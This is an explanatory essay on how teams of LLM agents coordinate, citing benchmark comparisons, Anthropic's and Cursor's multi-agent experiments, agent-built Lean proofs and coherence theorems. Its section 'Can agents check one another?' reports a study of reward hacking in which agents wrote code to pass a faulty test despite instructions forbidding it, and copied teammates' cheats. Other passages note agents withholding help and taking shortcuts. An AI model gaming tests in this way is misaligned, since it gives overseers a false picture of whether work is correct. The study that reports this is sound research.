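To learn whether separate contexts help or hurt, someone has to compare designs that have equal resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, attempted this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every design the same tools and task prompts, and they ran 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five designs:

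- A single agent does everything in one context.
- In an independent team, agents work without communicating, and the software joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead divides the task, checks the helpers' results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a lead, but its helpers can also message one another.

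The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each of the six benchmarks and how far above or below that rate two of the team designs scored.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
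| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

On financial analysis, central coordination raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, the independent team succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all team configurations was −0.3%, but this average is not very informative because individual results varied so much.

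The financial questions can be divided among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the lead needs only their conclusions. PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps that depend on earlier ones. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into position and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The first two contributed nothing, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

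The study's largest losses bear on the claim about shared internal state because they came on a benchmark where all the agents could see the state of the world. The agents seem to have failed mainly because they used their budget to divide up and discuss a task that required neither.

#### Less context or less time to think?

Kim and colleagues matched the designs for total computation, at an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. This is a fair way to compare how well the designs use the same amount of computation, but the teams then differ from the single agent in two ways. Their members can't see one another's contexts, and each member has only a share of the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If the totals were equal, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, the centralised team about 170 and the hybrid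 team about 110, and almost any agent would do worse with so few tokens for reasoning.

The independent teams' results suggest that this effect is large. These teams did worst on PlanCraft, even though their agents exchanged no messages in which information could get lost. Smaller budgets for each agent and crude merging of the results could explain much of the drop in performance.

The token totals may not have been equal, either. Kim and colleagues also report that single agents achieved five times as much success per thousand tokens as hybrid teams, although their success rates were nearly the same. If the totals had been equal, success per token would have been nearly the same too. The teams may have used extra tokens that the matching did not count, in which case each agent had more tokens to work with than the figures above imply.

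A cleaner experiment would run the same team twice with the same budget per agent, once with a shared transcript of everything the members do and once without. The two runs would then differ only in access to shared context, though reading the transcript would use some of the budget.

At seven turns, the trials were also too short for a single agent to fill its context window or be much affected by its own earlier mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about the long tasks on which single agents lose track. On those tasks, agents with separate contexts might do better relative to a single agent because each starts with a clean context, or worse because a longer project contains more unstated decisions.

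#### What does a 17-fold error figure measure?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. Single agents already failed more than half the time, so the first figure cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

The figures measure what the researchers call trace-level error amplification. They analysed the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. Task-level amplification, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for centralised teams was 1.01.

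The trace-level measure is hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to coordination failures, but elsewhere reports no such failures in independent teams, whose agents don't coordinate. The measure also had no clear effect on success in the statistical model after controlling for the other features of a design (p = 0.66). The ranking is plausible, since a lead agent that checks results before combining them should stop some errors, but the 17.2 figure doesn't measure how much worse the final results were.

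Kim and colleagues' data on context omissions bear more directly on Yan's argument. A context omission occurs when an agent fails to use a fact or decision already established in the record. The rate was 15.8–25.2% for single agents, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. If separate contexts mainly caused agents to lose track of earlier decisions, teams should have made more of these errors than single agents. A lead agent that gathers and checks everyone's results may use the record better than a single agent that has all of it in its context window.

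The lead's overview may still matter less than the helpers' skill. On BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, a weak lead with strong helpers did better than a strong lead with weak helpers.

#### How far does the pattern generalise?

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success from the language model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that used only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained almost as much (R² = 0.360), so the details of coordination added very little. The researchers also gave each design one value per coordination measure and used it for every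 benchmark, so the statistical model can't reliably separate the effects of a design's different features.

The model picked the best design for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, these configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the model predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not seen.

The researchers' best-known result is that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents rarely helps. This rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark they tested it on. Teams may still be useful as models improve, because people tend to give better models harder tasks, which brings the success rate back down.

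The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it looks. In the test that accounts for having only six benchmarks, the clearest surviving result is that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The separate term for a ceiling on the value of extra agents was only suggestive after correction. The two benchmarks used for checking had just 20 tasks per configuration, so each score is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

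### When agents can talk but don't pool what they know

The two agents that had to combine their coin tosses failed because they couldn't communicate. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments show that agents often fail even with a way to communicate.

Anthropic asked groups of four agents to discuss two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then vote for one. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and groups of people often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

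Over 400 trials per model, groups of agents running most models chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran on.

The single-agent result shows that the models could understand the evidence. The groups failed because some agents didn't mention what only they knew, or because others gave it too little weight once a consensus had formed. One shared memory would have solved the problem, but a better model solved most of it while the contexts stayed separate. With the single agent's score set to 100%, the weaker groups fell short by 64 to 83 percentage points and the Mythos 5 groups by about 15, so the better model removed roughly three-quarters or more of the shortfall.

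Making agents more willing to believe each other would be an unsafe way to remove the rest. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent in a team has to take a lone dissenter with real evidence seriously, but discount one that contradicts reliable sources. An agent that holds all the facts avoids much of this problem, although it still has to judge their sources.

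*More Capable, Less Cooperative* found that capability did not predict cooperation across eight models, all of which were told to help their teammates and lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result. Some models lacked the skill to coordinate, while others had the skill but withheld help. Without merging the agents' memories, an explicit protocol roughly doubled the performance of the first group, and a small reward for sharing improved the performance of the second.

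### Eighty agents build a game

Agents in the pooled-facts test had to agree on one answer. In a software project, they also have to make their work fit together, often while other agents are changing the code. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a set of proposed edits that could be merged into the main version.

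Two measures of how the agents worked together are merge rate, the fraction of the group's pull requests that it merged, and code sharing. Code sharing is roughly the proportion of code in the files an agent worked on that other agents wrote. It is zero if an agent works only on its own files, and close to one if it mostly makes small contributions to other agents' files. A group can have a high merge rate without much coordination if its agents don't edit each other's files.

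The model generations behaved quite differently:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and they then abandoned them. With 80 agents, the Sonnet group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus group 980, and they merged very few. The merge rate fell steeply as the groups grew.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by keeping to their own files.
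- Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes and also shared a relatively large amount of code.

The Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 results are close to what Yan predicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicts by dividing up the code so that fewer decisions could clash, which works only when the project can be divided that way. Sonnet 5 is the best evidence here that agents with separate contexts can work on the same material without constantly conflicting. It was the newest model in the test but not from Anthropic's most capable line, so something other than general capability probably explains its result.

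The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 5's groups built something coherent. The games were bad whichever model built them, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Anthropic blamed the models' poor taste, which a shared memory wouldn't improve. Prescribing roles didn't help much, and neither did putting one agent nominally in charge as chief executive. The experiment also didn't have a single agent build the same game, so we can't tell how much the groups lost by being separate.

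Groups do better when their members don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. If one agent missed a flaw, the others' findings were still valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that searched assigned parts of the code without communicating found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

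Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents in a Stanford study lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared one coding job. Diyi Yang, the senior author, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than a lack of coding skill. On that view, agents need to get better at telling each other what they are doing and at acting on what they are told.

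### Which failures would shared state prevent?

An agent team can fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and their annotators agreed closely on how to apply them (κ = 0.88). They grouped these failures into poorly specified tasks or roles, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. These groups don't separate failures caused by a lack of shared state from other failures, so it is more useful here to ask whether information went missing, the agents' aims conflicted, or nobody checked the result.

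The case for shared state is strongest when one agent has information that the others lack. If that agent never mentions a decisive fact, the others can't use it, whereas a common memory would show it to them. Such a memory would help less when an agent receives the fact and ignores it, as Grok 4.20 ignored its own notes in YC-Bench. A large common record also fills up each agent's context window. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents read from and write to a common store as needed. This avoids sending all information through a lead agent, which may drop important details when it summarises, but agents can still duplicate work or keep responding to each other's notes without making progress.

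Sharing information does not resolve conflicting aims, because agents can know everything about each other and still disagree. If a user tells three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, a shared memory will reveal the conflict sooner, but someone still has to choose the language. A single agent given all three instructions would face the same contradiction, although it might notice and ask the user before doing any damage.

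Poor verification affects both single agents and teams, and separate contexts can help with it. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic found that agents which only check another agent's work were consistently useful, without needing to know how the work was made. Their main weakness was approving work after one or two tests. Anthropic warns that a checker with no explicit criteria will approve almost anything. Both problems call for better tests, regardless of what the agents remember.

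Missing shared state therefore explains some of the deficit, but how much varies greatly by task. It explains nearly all of the shortfall in the pooled-facts experiment, where one agent with every fact almost never failed. It probably explains little of the loss on PlanCraft, where all the agents could see the inventory. It is a likely cause of the deficit in the Stanford pairs and the early game-building groups, but nobody has separated its effect from that of weak communication skills. The two explanations overlap, because agents that tell each other the right things have less need of a shared memory.

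Where researchers can measure the deficit, better models have removed much of it, even though the agents still have separate contexts. The most capable models in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the losses it found are probably larger than today's teams of agents would show on the same tasks. But a long project involves many handoffs, and a small risk of losing something essential at each one adds up, just as small error rates do over a single agent's steps.

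## How have teams of separate agents finished projects lasting days or weeks?

Agents can lose information at every handoff, yet several teams of agents have finished projects far too large for any one context window. These projects are the strongest counterexamples to the capability claim, that systems without shared internal state fail at long tasks. How strongly each one counts against the claim depends on what carried the project's state between agents, what caught errors, and how much people helped.

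### Cursor's planners and workers

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account of running hundreds of agents on a single software project. The first design gave every agent equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

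Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, and the software rejected a write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The record was now fairly robust, but the team still stalled. Agents made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or a whole feature.

The design that worked gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and submitted its changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. This fits Anthropic's observation that agents struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. In a different setting, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a designated leader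 and clearly stated priorities helped teams that shared a budget.

Cursor's agents, divided into planners and workers, ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. In another run, agents took over three weeks to move Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000.

The code repository and the planners' tasks recorded the state of these projects. It is less clear what caught the errors. Cursor tried an integrator agent for quality control but dropped it because it slowed the team down, and the workers resolved conflicts themselves. The framework change passed Cursor's automated tests but still needed careful review, and Lin reports the browser's size but not how well it works. These projects are good evidence that hundreds of agents can keep changing one codebase for weeks, but weaker evidence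 that the changes produce a sound product.

Cursor also had to wipe its agents' contexts periodically to counter drift and tunnel vision. That this helped suggests that what the agents had accumulated in their contexts was not what kept the team on course. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that models did better when they could not see their old mistakes. The choice of model also mattered. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

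### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify line by line. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians had expected the Lean version to take years. According to Anthropic, the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

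Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving the project to Prove2Me, a platform that one of its researchers had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

Prove2Me stores each theorem statement as a card. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can write several smaller statements and prove in Lean that together they imply the original. The smaller statements become new cards, linked to the first. Any agent can ask the platform which unproved cards are ready to work on. Once every card beneath a theorem is proved, the platform marks that theorem as proved, then does the same for the theorems above it. On the evening of day 11, one statement was proved, and within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including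 Fermat's Last Theorem.

This structure avoids most of the problems that Yan predicted for separate agents. An agent that uses a lemma needs to know what it states, but not how anyone proved it or which approaches failed. The decisions that affect other agents' work are mostly in the statements and definitions, which everyone can read. If two agents rely on incompatible definitions, Lean reports an error when someone tries to combine their work. The agents who wrote two halves of a booking system with different date formats would have had no such warning.

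The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the coordination platform "the only variable" between the failure and the later success. That is too strong, because the harness was also new and the failed attempts left behind code that makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. Nobody ran the two setups side by side. Still, Anthropic saw the agents lose the project's state, gave them an accurate record of it, and saw the problem go away.

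#### What the agents knew about their own progress

The agents were often wrong about how much work remained. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* is a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening. On day 10, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes. They also underestimated some work. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that its proof depended on a theorem expected to take months.

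These errors did little harm because the graph didn't depend on anyone's estimates. The project's forecast of when it would finish was poor, but it had an exact list of what was still unproved, which the agents needed to choose their next task.

Lean rejects invalid proofs but doesn't flag false statements, which agents can waste days trying to prove. So other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On day 11, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. A second agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

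At 5:51 p.m. the same day, an agent noticed that it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation, and corrected the error. At 8:25 p.m., an agent found the same kind of mistake in a lemma it had already approved, but only because another agent had objected. The project used both self-monitoring and outside review, and neither caught every error.

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, agents still set out to verify the result. One told the project's readers that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had compiled each proof separately, so the team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single Lean project and ran two outside checking tools. One of them, nanoda, is an independent version of the part of Lean that checks proofs. Such precautions are worthwhile because Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s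 Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

Because the agents worked separately, they also duplicated work. Roughly 40% of the theorem statements in the project's files are exact copies of statements in other files, and over 300 files declare the same basic lemma, which someone with the whole project in mind would have proved once. The parts still fit together without contradiction, so the proof has joint coherence in the strict sense.

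### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November 2026, a team of 1,000 agents repeated the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. It used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and its proof was a seventh as long. Martin explains that one lead agent had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, to save finished work in a repository, where a grader checked it. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log what they had done.

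The database reliably did what Cursor's agents had tried to do with a text file and a lock. Its software handles simultaneous writes, so the agents using it could not block one another by forgetting to release a lock, as Cursor's had. The agents using the database could still have written misleading notes in it.

The agents had a lot of help from the start:

- The final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description.
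- A one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, and the definitions that the statements use.
- 47 lemmas that the first project had already proved.
- The division into a lead and helpers.
- 19 automatic reminders to the lead of how much time remained, each encouraging it to keep going.

The list of milestones matters most because choosing the right intermediate statements is a large part of planning a proof, and the team received 59 of them. The reminders matter too, because giving up early is a common failure of task coherence and the harness helped prevent it. The run is good evidence that separate agents can carry out a long plan, but weaker evidence that they can devise one and stick to it unprompted.

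Even so, no agent can have had the whole project in its context window at once. The finished proof was about 1.9 million lines, a seventh of 13 million, so it would overflow a million-token window even if each line took only one token. The team wrote about 2 billion tokens in total. Any overview the lead had must have come from summaries, database queries and the list of milestones.

### Twenty-four days on the longest proof

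The company Axiom completed a still larger formal proof, with more human direction. It formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

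A plan written in advance held much of the project's state. The blueprint that the agents received at the start had 108 milestones and material from 139 papers and books, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the project was divided into about 380 small tasks. Lean caught errors that people had missed for decades. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, and the most serious required a different route through part of the proof.

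Cureton and colleagues list 31 human contributors, who probably did some of the work of keeping track of the whole project. This makes it the weakest of the mathematical counterexamples, though it does show that the method works at a larger scale. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, used thousands of agents to translate textbooks into Lean, with similar ingredients: formal checks, version control, and a scheduler that accounts for dependencies between results.

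Duplication on the scale of the Fermat proof may be avoidable. A week after the classification, Axiom released a translation into Lean of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the translation as a single integrated library. But the reference work was already organised as a whole, so the agents and staff did not have to work out that organisation themselves.

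### One agent that restarts 47 times

For the proofs, many agents each did part of the work at the same time. A single agent can also be cut off from its own earlier work if it loses its context and has to rely on notes. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ten days to reproduce a published machine learning result. The original result was that a model collapses in training if it learns from outputs that are too out of date, and that a certain correction keeps it stable.

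A main agent, called the driver, wakes on a timer, reads its files, decides what to do, hands work to other sessions, writes the new state back and stops. The files cover seven levels of work, from single tool calls that take seconds to the overall goal, which takes a week. Each file has a size limit and summarises the level below. The driver may read at most forty lines of any log and has to delegate any further reading. The harness keeps the driver's session open until the driver has updated a checkpoint file.

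After a restart, the driver reads the checkpoint, then its human supervisor's decisions, the plan, the open questions and the current experiments. It also keeps a journal, which it relies on over the checkpoint if the journal is newer.

The driver was activated 211 times and lost its context 47 times. It ran 438 worker sessions and about 40 experiments, and it reproduced the published result at two model sizes. Nijkamp and colleagues report that it kept track of the project through every reset.

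The project used several kinds of checks for errors. Before each experiment, the agent wrote down success criteria and a stopping rule. A reviewer with no conversation history read the plan and evidence before major steps, and made seven critical findings in 30 reviews. In one review, it found that a planned set of test tasks could be passed without solving them. A person checked in once a day, and the agent escalated 25 questions.

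One lesson recorded during the campaign changed how workers behaved. A worker watching a running job ended its turn too soon, which left a machine idle. After this first happened, a rule against it was added to every worker's instructions. After it happened again, the rule was built into the harness, which then prevented workers from stopping while their jobs were running. The problem did not recur. Agents in YC-Bench wrote good rules in their notes and then broke them, which they could not have done if software had enforced the rules.

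Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof. They did not compare the design with one that lacked the layered files, so how much each part contributed is unknown. The campaign does show that ten days of research can be done without continuous context throughout.

### How far do these successes generalise?

| Project | What carried the state | What caught errors | What people supplied |
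|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser and framework change | Code repository, planners' tasks | Workers, a judge agent, automated tests | Goals, roles, prompts, review |
| Fermat in 11 days | Graph of statements | Lean, agents reviewing statements | Goal, platform, occasional priorities |
| Fermat in 28.7 hours | Repository and database | Lean | Milestones, lemmas, definitions, roles, reminders |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Blueprint, Lean code | Lean, staff | Blueprint and daily direction |
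| Machine-learning campaign | Layered summary files | Stopping rules, a fresh reviewer, a person | Goal, budget, answers to 25 questions |

Mathematics in Lean is close to an ideal case for separate agents. In the formula for long tasks, success depends on e(1 − d), the rate of errors that nothing repairs. Lean catches practically every invalid step, so d is close to one for errors of logic, and an agent can fail often and still succeed. If each attempt at a lemma has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts works is about 90%, and Lean identifies which one. The failed attempts use tokens but leave no errors in the proof.

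Those 22 attempts would be much less useful without a reliable check, because the team would not know which to keep. Kim and colleagues could recover their coding agents' lost solutions only because the researchers already had the answer.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prove2Me* that Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. They cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their source. Prove2Me therefore has people review a small core made up of the goal, its definitions and the main milestones. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the goal is one line long and a tool confirmed that it matched the standard version, but nobody can define a good web browser or business plan in one line.

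The work is also unusually easy to divide. METR excludes tasks that people could easily split up from its time horizons, so a divisible project that would take people years isn't comparable to a multi-year horizon on METR's scale. The Fermat proof was harder to organise than thousands of unrelated problems because its lemmas depended on one another, but what one lemma needed from another was an exact statement. In the controlled comparisons of team designs, teams did badly when each step depended on the last in ways that took a lot of discussion.

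People chose the goal in every case, so these projects don't show whether a team of agents could choose between competing aims, or keep to one after its instructions stopped being clear. The published projects are also a biased sample, because companies are more likely to publish ones that worked. Anthropic and Cursor described failed attempts, but only ones that came before an eventual success.

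### Can agents check one another?

In projects without a proof checker, other agents do much of the checking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows one way this can go wrong. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

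Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and the software labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that next saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly every entry was labelled as rejected. The formula for long tasks assumes that a repaired error does no further damage, but here a rejected cheat could still give the next agent a method to copy.

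Warnings from honest teammates worked best early on. When the record did not label the cheat, a single warning in the team's chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

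A proof checker is a stronger safeguard than such peers because it applies the same rules no matter how many bad proofs it has checked. But Vaid did not compare peers with a proof checker, and the trouble started with a faulty automatic test. Lean has the advantage of being correct as well as automatic. The nearest equivalent to this kind of cheating in a Lean project would be to weaken a definition until the theorem became easy, which is why people review the definitions.

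The experiments also suggest that a shared memory may not make teams more reliable, because cheating spread through the same record that lets agents build on one another's work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Handing the work to a fresh agent with only written notes gave some protection, with corresponding figures of 39% and 32%.

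This effect varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Is the self-monitoring missing, or in another form?

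On one reading, these teams lack integrated self-monitoring. No agent had the whole Fermat proof in its context. The graph stored what was proved but could not act on it, and Lean checked each step without any information about the plan. The project finished even though the agents' estimates of their own progress were off by a factor of ten or more.

However, each agent constantly doubted, rechecked and corrected itself within its own context, as the excerpts from the Fermat run show. These projects had no single part that monitored everything, but they are not evidence that agents could do without monitoring their own pieces of the work.

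Alternatively, the record and the lead agent may do the monitoring in another form. Agents used the graph, which tracked the project's progress, to decide what to prove next. Whether that counts as integrated monitoring depends on whether the graph is part of the system, and the extended mind argument offers a reason to include it. Nearly all of these teams also had a person or agent with an overview of the project, such as Cursor's planners, the lead in the second Fermat run, Nijkamp's driver or Axiom's staff.

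The strict version of the capability claim, which requires a single working memory behind every decision, fails on either reading. An agent working on a lemma made thousands of small decisions without consulting the graph, and when it did consult the graph, it read a few of some 30,000 cards. The failed Fermat attempts and Cursor's first team support a looser claim, that something has to keep an accurate account of the whole project and that agents have to act on it.

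It is harder to say whether an accurate record is enough or whether some agent also needs an overview. Cursor's second design had a workable record but no planners, and it stalled. But its record was a plain file, and its agents were less capable than those of late 2026. A better test would be to repeat the thousand-agent run without a lead and let the agents choose their own tasks from the database.

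*Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which agents that fail to prove a lemma report why, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof decides whether to give advice, correct the lemma or replan that part. With Claude Opus 5, the system proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while the same model in its standard coding agent proved 19. This suggests that seeing the whole proof helps, but Maestro differs from the standard agent in several other ways. A better test would compare Maestro with a copy whose coordinator could see only the part of the proof that had failed.

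Researchers could also falsify the record, as Xie altered the monitor's output in the simulated forager. They might mark an unproved statement as proved and watch what the agents did. If the agents kept working as though the statement were proved until the final recheck failed, they were relying on the record alone to keep track of the project. If an agent noticed the discrepancy early, at least one of them had its own understanding of the whole project, independent of the record.

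Nijkamp's campaign was in effect another such test, because the harness repeatedly replaced the driver with a fresh session. The project survived, so its overview did not depend on continuous memory inside the agent. But each new session formed an overview from the summaries before making decisions, so the campaign can't show that an overview is unnecessary. Testing that would require a similar ten-day run with a driver that saw only its current task, on work where no proof checker could catch its mistakes.

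## What do coherence theorems require of an agent?

The usual argument for the pressure claim is that an agent gains by repairing incoherent preferences. Once it has repaired them all, it should act as though it had a single measure of how good each outcome is.

The mathematics behind this reasoning comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent if both hold. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

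- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers a fast flight to a slow one also prefers a 50% chance of the fast flight to a 50% chance of the slow one, if the alternative in both cases is a cancellation.
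- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A small enough risk of cancellation is worth taking for a better flight, and a large enough one is not.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome o a number, its utility, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P(o | X) u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) u(o)

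Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a fast flight has a utility of 10, a comfortable one 6 and a cancellation 0. The agent will give up a guaranteed comfortable flight for a gamble between the fast flight and a cancellation if the chance of the fast flight is above 60%.

### How a money pump works

The theorem doesn't show that breaking an axiom harms an agent. The usual argument that it does is the money pump. The travel-booking program prefers a cheap ticket to a fast one, a fast one to a comfortable one, and a comfortable one to a cheap one. No utilities fit these preferences, because the cheap ticket's utility would have to be higher than itself.

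Suppose the program holds the cheap ticket and will pay $20 to exchange any ticket for one it prefers. A seller offers the comfortable ticket, then the fast one, then the cheap one again. The program accepts all three offers and ends up with the cheap ticket and $60 less, and the seller can repeat the cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes the same cycle with a job candidate who keeps slipping a dean $20 to swap contracts.

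A program that knows all the offers in advance can avoid this. At the second offer, it predicts that accepting the fast ticket will lead it to buy back the cheap one. It prefers keeping the comfortable ticket to ending up with the cheap one and less money, so it declines the offer.

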